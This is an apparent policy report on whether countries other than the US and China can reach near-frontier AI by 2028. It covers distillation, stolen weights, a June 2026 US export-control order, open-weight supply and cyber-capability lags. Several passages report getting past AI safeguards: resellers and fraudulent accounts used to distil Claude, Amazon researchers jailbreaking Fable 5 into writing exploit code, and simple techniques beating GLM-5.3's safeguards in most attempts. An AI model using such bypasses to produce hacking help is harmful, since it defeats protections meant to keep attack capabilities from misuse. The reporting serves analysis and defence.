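A laboratory that is behind can use a published method without repeating the experiments that led to it. DeepSeek's papers, for example, describe a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Any laboratory, including OpenAI, can use both. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each kind of copying helps laboratories with little computing power more than those with a lot. Published methods mostly don't, so the leader can still use its larger budget to train a better model.

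Leading companies can close this channel by keeping their research secret, and American ones increasingly do. Chinese developers of open-weight models often publish detailed papers alongside the weights, so if they stopped releasing weights, followers would probably lose the papers too.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, though Epoch AI points out that others move from poorer laboratories to richer ones. Hiring can help a company catch up with the leaders if it also has enough chips, as xAI did. High pay at the leading companies limits this movement, and governments can restrict it too. In July 2026 Chinese authorities were investigating whether Manus, a start-up with ties to Meta, had broken export-control law by trying to leave China, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026),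 a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, favours laboratories that are behind. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them, although the evidence is patchy.

DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller Qwen models, a technique called distillation. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. This difference suggests that the savings depend heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part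 of its method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it.

Distillation also cannot transfer all of a large model's ability to a small one. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. A good reasoning model also still needs its own reinforcement learning.

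In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

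| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Rough amount of text (tokens) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion | Coding agents, use of tools |

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. The other two figures assume exchanges of the same length. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's data would have cost $1.5 million, less than a thousandth of the $2 billion that a frontier project needs for computing.

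Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic also claims that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and it uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, which it supports. This claim is harder to assess, because Anthropic counted exchanges without measuring how much they improved anyone's model. DeepSeek's campaign looks too small to explain much of that progress. Developers have needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, four times what DeepSeek would have collected, though using Claude to grade answers requires less text.

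A developer that relies on distillation will normally stay behind, because it can only copy a model that already exists. The delay can be short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If training then takes about three months, the follower will be roughly three months behind the best public model, and further behind any model the leader has kept private. It can catch up only by adding its own improvements.

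Anthropic now looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic, checks some customers more carefully and shares what it finds with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. Selling the best models only to selected customers would be a more reliable defence.

A French or Korean developer that works with its government would risk a serious scandal if it used fake accounts. If the licence allows, it can instead distil an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody can detect or block it. Middle powers' access to distillation therefore depends heavily on the supply of open weights. Even distilling open-weight models could become riskier. FDD cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry has discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

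### Stolen weights

A state that steals a model immediately gains its capabilities. A model the size of Kimi K3, stored at four bits per parameter, is about 1.4 terabytes, a small fraction of the fifty terabytes that China took from Pentagon servers. A leak can have the same effect as theft. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the first Llama model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online.

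A country that stole a leading model would fall behind again with the leader's next release, unless it stole that one too or learned enough from the first to make its own. It would also need enough hardware to run the model and would have trouble selling access openly. Better security at the leading companies is the main way to prevent such theft. A stolen model would not resolve the forecasting question, because the country would not have pre-trained it.

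### The June 2026 order

A state that rents access to AI models can keep up with the public frontier for as long as the supplier and the supplier's government allow it. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could end that access quickly.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to help them repair their own code. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. The countries included eight in Europe, among them France and Germany, as well as Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales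 Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Organisations in six of the ten states that might plausibly train a near-frontier model were thus getting access to a model that Anthropic estimated other companies would need another six to 12 months to match.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, both built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of trusted partners.

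The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

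Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter did not explain the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic said it gave the same task to eight weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and all of them could write the same code. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

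FDD adds that an executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit new models for 30 days of voluntary testing, and that Anthropic released Fable without doing so. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Both accounts can be true, since Fable was released only a week after the order.

Before the restrictions on Anthropic ended, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it for a group of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks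 Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

The shutdown lasted 19 days, and the immediate loss was modest. Customers had used Fable for only three days and could return to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, though Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. Governments had more reason to worry about future orders, because this one came without notice, published criteria or, at first, any exception for allies. It was also the first time the United States had used export controls to cut off access to a model already in use. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

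Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use this power again. American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would resist, but they could not prevent the first order. The risk is greatest for the most capable models, which a state would most want to rent.

### Systems built from other companies' models

During the shutdown, the Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which it advertised as a frontier system without the risk of export controls. Fugu is a language model trained to manage other models. It either answers a request itself or divides the work among different companies' models, has the results checked and combines them into one answer. If one supplier cuts off access, Fugu can switch to another.

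Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* claims that Fugu Ultra performs "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on difficult tests of engineering, science and reasoning. Neither model was available to Fugu, which Sakana says matched them by combining weaker ones. Sakana measured Fugu's scores itself and took the other models' scores from their developers.

A combined system can outperform its parts because different models fail on different tasks. If three models each solve 60 percent of a set of problems and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them solves

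1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent.

This is a best case, because models tend to fail on the same hard problems and Fugu also has to select the right answer. Using several models also costs more, and a leading company can apply the same method to its own stronger models. Routing may therefore let a follower match the best single model for a while, but it probably does not remove the leader's advantage.

Fugu's protection against export controls is also limited. It could work around the June order because the order covered only two models. If Washington had cut off foreign access to all the leading American models, Fugu would have had to rely on Chinese and open-weight ones. Sakana plans to add more open models and its own, which would make Fugu less exposed. Fugu shows that a Japanese company can build a very good system on top of others' models, but it is weak evidence of whether Japan could pre-train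 a frontier model.

### The independence a state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even states starting with little or no AI capability can afford several kinds of independence, though not frontier training. Running a model on hardware the state controls costs at most a few hundred million dollars and protects the state if a foreign supplier withdraws. Fine-tuning a national model costs a few million and helps with languages that the market neglects. A team that can test and operate models costs tens of millions a year. Legal control over data, including the power to audit AI systems, costs relatively little.

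They advise governments to have critical organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The state should store the weights itself and practise switching to them, because a download site can close as easily as an online service. It also needs machines that can run the model. Moonshot, for example, recommends 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3.

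Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing and £500 million to domestic AI companies, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model. The firms are using Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain is buying the ability to run and test models. They see its remaining weakness as diplomatic, because money cannot guarantee access to American models.

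The package is a sensible precaution, but it protects more against losing access altogether than against falling behind. Much routine security work, such as reviewing code or sorting alerts, does not need a frontier model, but a state that wants the best available model will still depend on the United States or China.

### How long open weights will last

No government can recall an open-weight model that a state has already stored, but the supply of new ones is much less secure. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese, and so were most of its strongest rivals.

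Some companies have moved away from open releases, while others have moved towards them. Meta's Llama models are the most common base for national projects, but the company judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release after safety tests, according to consensusdrift. Meta has said it will eventually offer open versions of its new models. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Open weights attract users to a company that lacks the leaders' reputation, but they also let other firms sell the same model without having paid to train it. As training costs rise, more companies may decide they cannot afford to release their weights.

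Beijing wants both open models and control over them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the deployment of some models abroad but exempt online access to them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Middle powers would prefer the reverse, because China can cut off an online service but cannot take back weights. So far the system looks more like registration than a ban. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't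 stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai, another Chinese company, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model that month while the proposal was still pending. The planned rules are strictest on hacking. They would prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

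Washington could also limit the spread of capability through Chinese open-weight models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports in July 2026 that it might restrict access to these models drew two public letters of protest, one on behalf of 179 founders and companies and the other signed by companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case to officials that week. An American ban would not directly bind foreign governments, but it could still affect the many foreign customers who run open models through American cloud companies. The United States could also make access to its chips conditional on giving up Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on cooperation with China in exchange for American technology.

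Open models will probably still be coming out at the end of 2028, because it takes only one capable developer to keep releasing them. Of the 50 national projects that consensusdrift counted, 43 had released their models' weights or planned to, but these models are mostly weak. A single Chinese regulation could stop the best open releases all at once. Models with dangerous hacking abilities are the most likely to stay closed.

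### The lag if the supply stops

If Chinese companies alone stopped releasing weights, states would have to rely on new American open models, the best of which was about six months behind the frontier in early December. If all new releases stopped, a stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would go from three months behind the frontier to 15 within a year. It could still remain the best fallback for a long time, because Mistral's scores on Epoch's index have risen by only about 8.5 points a year. At that pace, its models would not pass even the older Kimi K3 until early 2028.

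A country that trains its own models would also lose much of the help it gets from distillation. Take the hypothetical country that spends $250 million a year, an eighth of the cost of a frontier project in late 2026. If the computing needed to match a given model halves every eight months and distillation cuts it threefold, the country matches today's frontier after

8 × log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 11 months,

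which is just inside the near-frontier limit. Without distillation, it takes 24 months. If the leaders and the Chinese companies also stopped publishing their methods, and the cost halved only once a year, it would take 36 months. The threefold saving is a guess based on Epoch AI's "several-fold", but any saving of that size could decide whether a middle power counts as near-frontier.

Middle powers could lose some of this help even if Chinese companies kept every model open. If American companies blocked distillation or kept their best models private, Chinese models would probably improve more slowly, and so would everything other countries build on them.

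Losing access would also give governments a stronger reason to pay for training. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where America's ability to deny its GPS signal led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe's system, Galileo, took more than a decade to go from political approval to its first services in 2016. A government that began only after losing access to AI models would have very little chance of reaching the frontier by 2028.

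## Published forecasts and a worked estimate

In February 2026, four months before the United States cut off Anthropic's foreign users, Leicht wrote that middle powers are "exceedingly unlikely" to build frontier models of their own. They have less capital, energy and talent than the leaders, and fewer chips. Their most ambitious plans would give them the computing power that American companies had a year earlier. Leicht also doubts some governments' hope that a new technique will make so much computing unnecessary, because the search for one also takes a lot of computing and the leading companies have already introduced several new techniques.

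### The price of a joint project

After the June order, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* that a coalition of democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model. He suggests the EU, Canada and Australia as founders, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
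| Payments to keep voters and industries on side, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| About 3,000 staff, including cash to replace the shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht warns that his chip figures could be far off. Together with the rented capacity, they imply computing costs of $75 billion to $81 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spends now. That is plausible for a project that must keep up with a company whose spending has been growing fourfold a year. South Korea's whole frontier project, at 16 trillion won, would cost about a fortieth as much.

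In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht added that the price rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so it would now be about $600 billion. He thinks the rich democracies could afford this between them, but that no treasury would agree to borrow for a venture that has no obvious customers and that Washington could cripple by withholding chips or coding agents. The coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials in return, but that would use up much of its bargaining power. Leicht concludes that "none of this will happen".

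If it did happen, Leicht would expect a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the data centres opened, and perhaps a frontier model two years after the launch. So although he is pessimistic about a middle power reaching the frontier, his view allows for one coming within twelve months of it. He accepts that companies can follow at a distance, but sees little point in funding one, because importing is cheaper as long as the United States keeps its best models available. If it restricts access to them, followers can no longer study or distil them, and a weaker model is no substitute.

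### The case for pooling

Abecassis and colleagues, from Oxford and about a dozen other institutions, think a partnership could produce competitive models for much less. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures cover a single run and a single cluster, while Leicht's cover a permanent rival to the American companies. But they also disagree with Leicht about how much a newcomer has to spend, arguing that clever design can make up for scale and citing DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral has become a much weaker example since they published their blueprint in November 2025.

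They also argue that the coalition could recruit the necessary people, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes emigrants, such as a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California. Citation counts also measure the influence of a researcher's papers, and writing influential papers takes different skills from keeping 100,000 chips running.

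The blueprint's assumptions about chips have proved the least accurate. It forecast that five European gigafactories would each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. According to Brookings, the European Commission did not open the tender for up to seven of them until 30 July 2026, with at most €10 billion of public money. The Commission also now favours industrial uses of AI over developing its own high-performance models, according to Ströbele Romero's *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026).

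The United States may also discourage a coalition before it forms. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August. The draft tells members of an American-led supply-chain group that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

Some Europeans still want to pool their efforts. In an open letter to Brussels, 59 founders and scientists warned that Europe is losing the AI race. One of them, Piotr Sankowski, blames separate national efforts in an interview in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026).

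The blueprint is more convincing as a plan for a near-frontier model than for a frontier one. Its authors project that a leading run in 2027 will cost $2.8 billion. If experiments bring the computing bill to four times that, and the cost of matching a given model falls 2.8-fold in a year, then matching the best model of 2027 a year later would cost

$2.8 billion × 4 / 2.8 = $4 billion.

A few governments could easily afford that together, but they would need to agree on a site, a leader and a budget within months to have a model ready by the end of 2028.

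### How much second best is worth

Carnegie scholars also describe four possible worlds, rather than predicting a single future, in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026). The worlds differ in whether frontier AI improves quickly or slowly and whether the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, is large or small. The article names them Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

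In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, China falls further behind, and Washington restricts the best models. A country's best protection may then be control of something the American industry needs. Winter-Levy argues that such control is useful in almost every future, so a government can pursue it before knowing which world it will face. The article does not give probabilities for the four worlds.

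Most of the other authors also disagree about the value of a second-best model. *Against Comparative Advantage* recommends that middle powers keep importing American AI but build national models as a fallback, because Washington may restrict the closed models and companies may stop releasing open ones. Chinese open models might also contain hidden behaviour that nobody can reliably detect. The essay suggests separate national laboratories that could merge later. Even an unused fallback would help a country negotiate with American suppliers.

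The competition economist Cristina Caffarra reaches a similar conclusion in criticizing a later proposal of Leicht's, under which European manufacturers would combine their data and expertise with American models and share the gains. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she objects that the proposal leaves open who controls the combined system once a factory depends on it. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which comes from having alternatives. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around one American model no longer has alternatives, and she does not expect contracts to protect it for long. She cites the example of European companies that built businesses on app stores and search engines, whose terms later changed to their disadvantage.

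Caffarra argues that open-weight models have narrowed the gap, so Europe need not accept whatever terms it is offered for the latest American models. She wants Europe to build its own infrastructure. Leicht thinks a model some months behind the frontier would give little protection in the future worth preparing for. Abecassis and colleagues agree, but think reaching the frontier will cost less than he expects.

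The evidence so far suggests that a few months' lag matters more for some uses than others. It already matters a great deal for hacking and cyber defence, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models, but much less for translating documents or sorting alerts. Caffarra's argument is therefore stronger for most factories than for an intelligence agency.

They also differ on whether American promises will hold. In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack author guywj proposes a way to test this. Middle powers would first pool what they control, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and Canadian energy, and bargain together for access. If that failed, the same coalition could build a model. He concedes that the Dutch machines alone gave Europe almost no leverage, because Washington could retaliate over security and trade. His plan could fail for the same reason as Leicht's,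 if the United States made separate deals with individual members, but finding that out would cost far less.

### Forecasts with numbers

None of these authors gives a probability that can be checked. Expert panels and prediction platforms have mostly asked when AI will reach some ability or which company will lead, and seldom which countries will stay within a year of the frontier. The closest published forecasts are of the number of large models. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models worldwide to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, but they don't break the total down by country. Epoch AI made a similar projection under several investment scenarios and warned that the number could rise too fast for such thresholds to remain practical.

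Forecasts of cost bear more directly on which countries can keep up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and 1,000 times the computing used for the largest models at the time of publication. Computing would therefore grow about fourfold a year for five years, close to the historical rate. At those prices, a middle power that reached the frontier in 2028 would struggle to stay there.

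So far, forecasts that assume steady trends seem more accurate than those that assume sudden jumps. Abecassis and colleagues cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while extending their own trend gave $1.15 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of hundreds of millions for a current frontier model is closer to the trend. But extending a trend can also produce a wrong forecast, as Dborin's did for open models.

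### A worked estimate for 2027 and 2028

The multipliers in this worked illustration are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own. The main question is whether an organisation based outside the United States and China will release a near-frontier model that it pre-trained from scratch. Only releases from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 count, because Mistral Medium 3 would otherwise have settled the question in May 2025.

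The starting point is the historical base rate. States with serious nuclear programmes succeeded at a rate of 4.2 percent a year, and the ten candidate states matched GPT-3 at 10 percent a year. The geometric mean of the two is 6.5 percent. Suppose that three states make a serious attempt, most plausibly South Korea, France and Japan. Over two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.065)^6 ≈ 33 percent.

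Japan is the least certain of the three. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations back Japan's new Noetra project, which plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, more than South Korea is buying, but its models are mainly for robots and industry.

A chance of 33 percent means odds of about 0.5, or one to two. Each kind of evidence then multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. Odds of *o* convert back into a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

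| Evidence | Multiplier | Plausible range | Odds so far | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical base rate | – | starting odds of 0.30–0.88 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Measured lags | 3 | 2–4.5 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Money and chips | 0.4 | 0.25–0.65 | 0.60 | 38% |
| People and organisations | 0.8 | 0.65–1 | 0.48 | 32% |
| National programmes | 2 | 1.3–3 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Copying | 1.5 | 1.1–2 | 1.44 | 59% |

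Measured lags raise the odds by a factor of three because several candidates were within the limit in 2025. The factor would be higher, but France appears to have dropped out since then.

Rising costs, by contrast, lower the multiplier. By the earlier estimates, matching a year-old frontier model will cost six to twelve times as much at the end of 2028 as it does now. A release in late 2027 would cost less, so the multiplier is higher than the 2028 cost alone would suggest.

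The organisational evidence is mixed. Four companies came close to the frontier in 14 to 19 months, which is within the two years, but Aleph Alpha gave up, and governments tend to be slower than start-ups. South Korea's frontier project is due to begin in March 2027, leaving 22 months.

National programmes raise the odds mostly because South Korea has approved the money for its frontier project and South Korean developers have already achieved a lot with few chips. The multiplier would be higher if Europe had not turned towards industrial uses.

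The multiplier for copying is modest because past results already include some of its benefits. But the best open-weight model is now only about three months behind the frontier, so developers have a much better model to distil than they had in 2025.

The multipliers are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges at once, or all at the top. If their errors are independent, the combined error on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of their squares. The final odds of 1.44 could then be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7, which gives a probability range of 35 to 80 percent.

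A different base rate could put the estimate outside that range. With the same multipliers, the 8 percent base rate from states merely able to build a bomb would give 20 percent, and the 88 percent base rate from GPT-3, applied to all ten states, would give 95 percent. Some evidence also counts twice, since South Korea's budget is one reason to include the country among the three serious attempts. The true figure is therefore more likely to be below 59 percent than above it.

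Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, which allows a rough check. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed 2.8-fold, matching a year-old frontier model takes about a thirteenth of the compute used for the latest one. The models they count are therefore roughly those with enough compute to qualify. Two years would bring about 30 such models. If one in 30 comes from a middle power, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent.

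The one-in-30 figure is a guess. South Korea alone produced eight of Epoch's notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. South Korea's share of the three countries' total was 8 percent, but most of its models are far smaller than the leading ones.

### Within six months, and three states at once

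The stricter question is whether one state will come within six months. Of the six middle-power results within twelve months so far, counting Microsoft's French figure and Mistral Medium 3 as the same one, two were also within six. They are Mistral Large 2, at 3.5 months, and South Korea's best model of 2025, at 5.9. A third is probably too high a share for the future. On the earlier cost assumptions, matching a six-month-old model at the end of 2028 would cost $4.4 billion to $7.8 billion, about three times as much as matching a year-old one. With a share of one in five, the chance is

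0.59 × 0.2 ≈ 12 percent.

If the share is between 10 and 30 percent, and the chance of coming within twelve months is between 35 and 80 percent, the estimate ranges from 4 to 24 percent.

Whether three or more states will come within twelve months depends on how far their fortunes rise and fall together. If frontier costs level off, all of them benefit, and if Washington restricts chips, nearly all of them suffer. Take two equally likely futures, one in which an average of *m* = 1.8 states succeed and one in which *m* = 0.4. If successes within each future are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), which gives 83 and 33 percent. The average is 58 percent, close to the estimate above. The chance of three or more is

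1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2),

which gives 27 percent in the good future, 1 percent in the bad one and 14 percent on average. South Korea and France account for much of the total, however, and a third success would have to come from a weaker candidate. About 10 percent is therefore a better estimate. Microsoft's ranking had five such countries at once in 2025, so an estimate this low assumes that most of them have fallen behind since, as France appears to have done.

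### If copying stops

Suppose that early in 2027 Chinese companies stop releasing weights, American companies block distillation, and both publish less about their methods. Without the savings from distillation, the copying multiplier might fall from 1.5 to 0.4, and the odds from 1.44 to 0.38.

| Outcome in 2027 or 2028 | Copying continues | Copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| At least one state within twelve months | 59% (35–80%) | 28% (12–51%) |
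| At least one state within six months | 12% (4–24%) | 3% (1–10%) |
| Three or more states within twelve months | 10% (1–27%) | 1% (0–3%) |

The six-month figure falls furthest in the single-state rows because a developer that cannot copy needs time to rediscover each advance. The table assumes that, without copying, only one in ten successes would come within six months, instead of one in five.

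Stored models would reduce the impact at first. A developer could keep distilling its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro for a while, so a country that released a model in 2027 would have a much better chance than one that waited until 2028.

The forecast also measures middle powers against the best public model. If American companies kept their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, the public frontier would advance more slowly and a middle power could meet the twelve-month standard more easily. It could then count as near-frontier while falling further behind the leading companies' best models.

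## What the spread means for agreements on dangerous capabilities

General measures of lag average over many abilities, but an agreement on dangerous capabilities has to deal with specific ones. For each dangerous capability, the lag is how long governments and companies have to prepare before people outside the first developer's control can use it.

### Lags on dangerous tasks

Most of the evidence concerns hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared open and closed models in October 2026 on a version of Epoch's index that uses only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these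 scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch counted the months up to October, but Z.ai had the model earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners. That was roughly four to five months after OpenAI's models had passed the same level. This shorter gap is a better guide to when a Chinese company had the capability, while Epoch's figure is a better guide to when anyone could download it.

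Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets similar results. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on attacks against simulated networks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open models had matched it by 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 about equal on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

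Lyptus Research estimated that the best open model lags the best closed model by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus used 291 tasks to measure how long a human expert would need for the hardest hacking tasks a model can complete, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures hold, the best open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

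The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found a larger difference. Kimi K3 completed the simulated intrusion far less often than the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On a separate benchmark of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

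The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores overstate the help ordinary customers would get from those models. The simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberately built route for the attacker, so the result is good evidence about small, badly defended networks but weak evidence about well-defended ones.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. A model's answers to test questions are a poor guide to what a novice could do with its help in a laboratory, so the lag in biology is more uncertain than the lag in hacking.

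### From one company to anyone with the hardware

In a recent example, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview took about nine months to spread from one company to the public. Anthropic's staff had the model from late February 2026. Selected outside organisations got it in April, when OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking. Z.ai had a slightly weaker model by mid-August, just under six months after Anthropic's staff began using theirs. Anyone could download Z.ai's model by October and, in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor in AISI's tests.

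Closed models usually come with safeguards and monitoring, which an open-weight developer cannot enforce after release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but they also report that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, independently rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

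The table gives a general timeline, counted from when an American company first uses a model internally. It assumes that the company keeps the model private for two months, that a Chinese developer then needs four to five months to match it, and that the developer publishes the weights within another two months. If nobody publishes weights, other states have to train their own models. The table gives two estimates for that case, one based on Mistral's recent lag of about 16 months and the other on the 24 months that a country with an eighth of a frontier budget would need without distillation. Both estimates also include the two months in which the American model is private.

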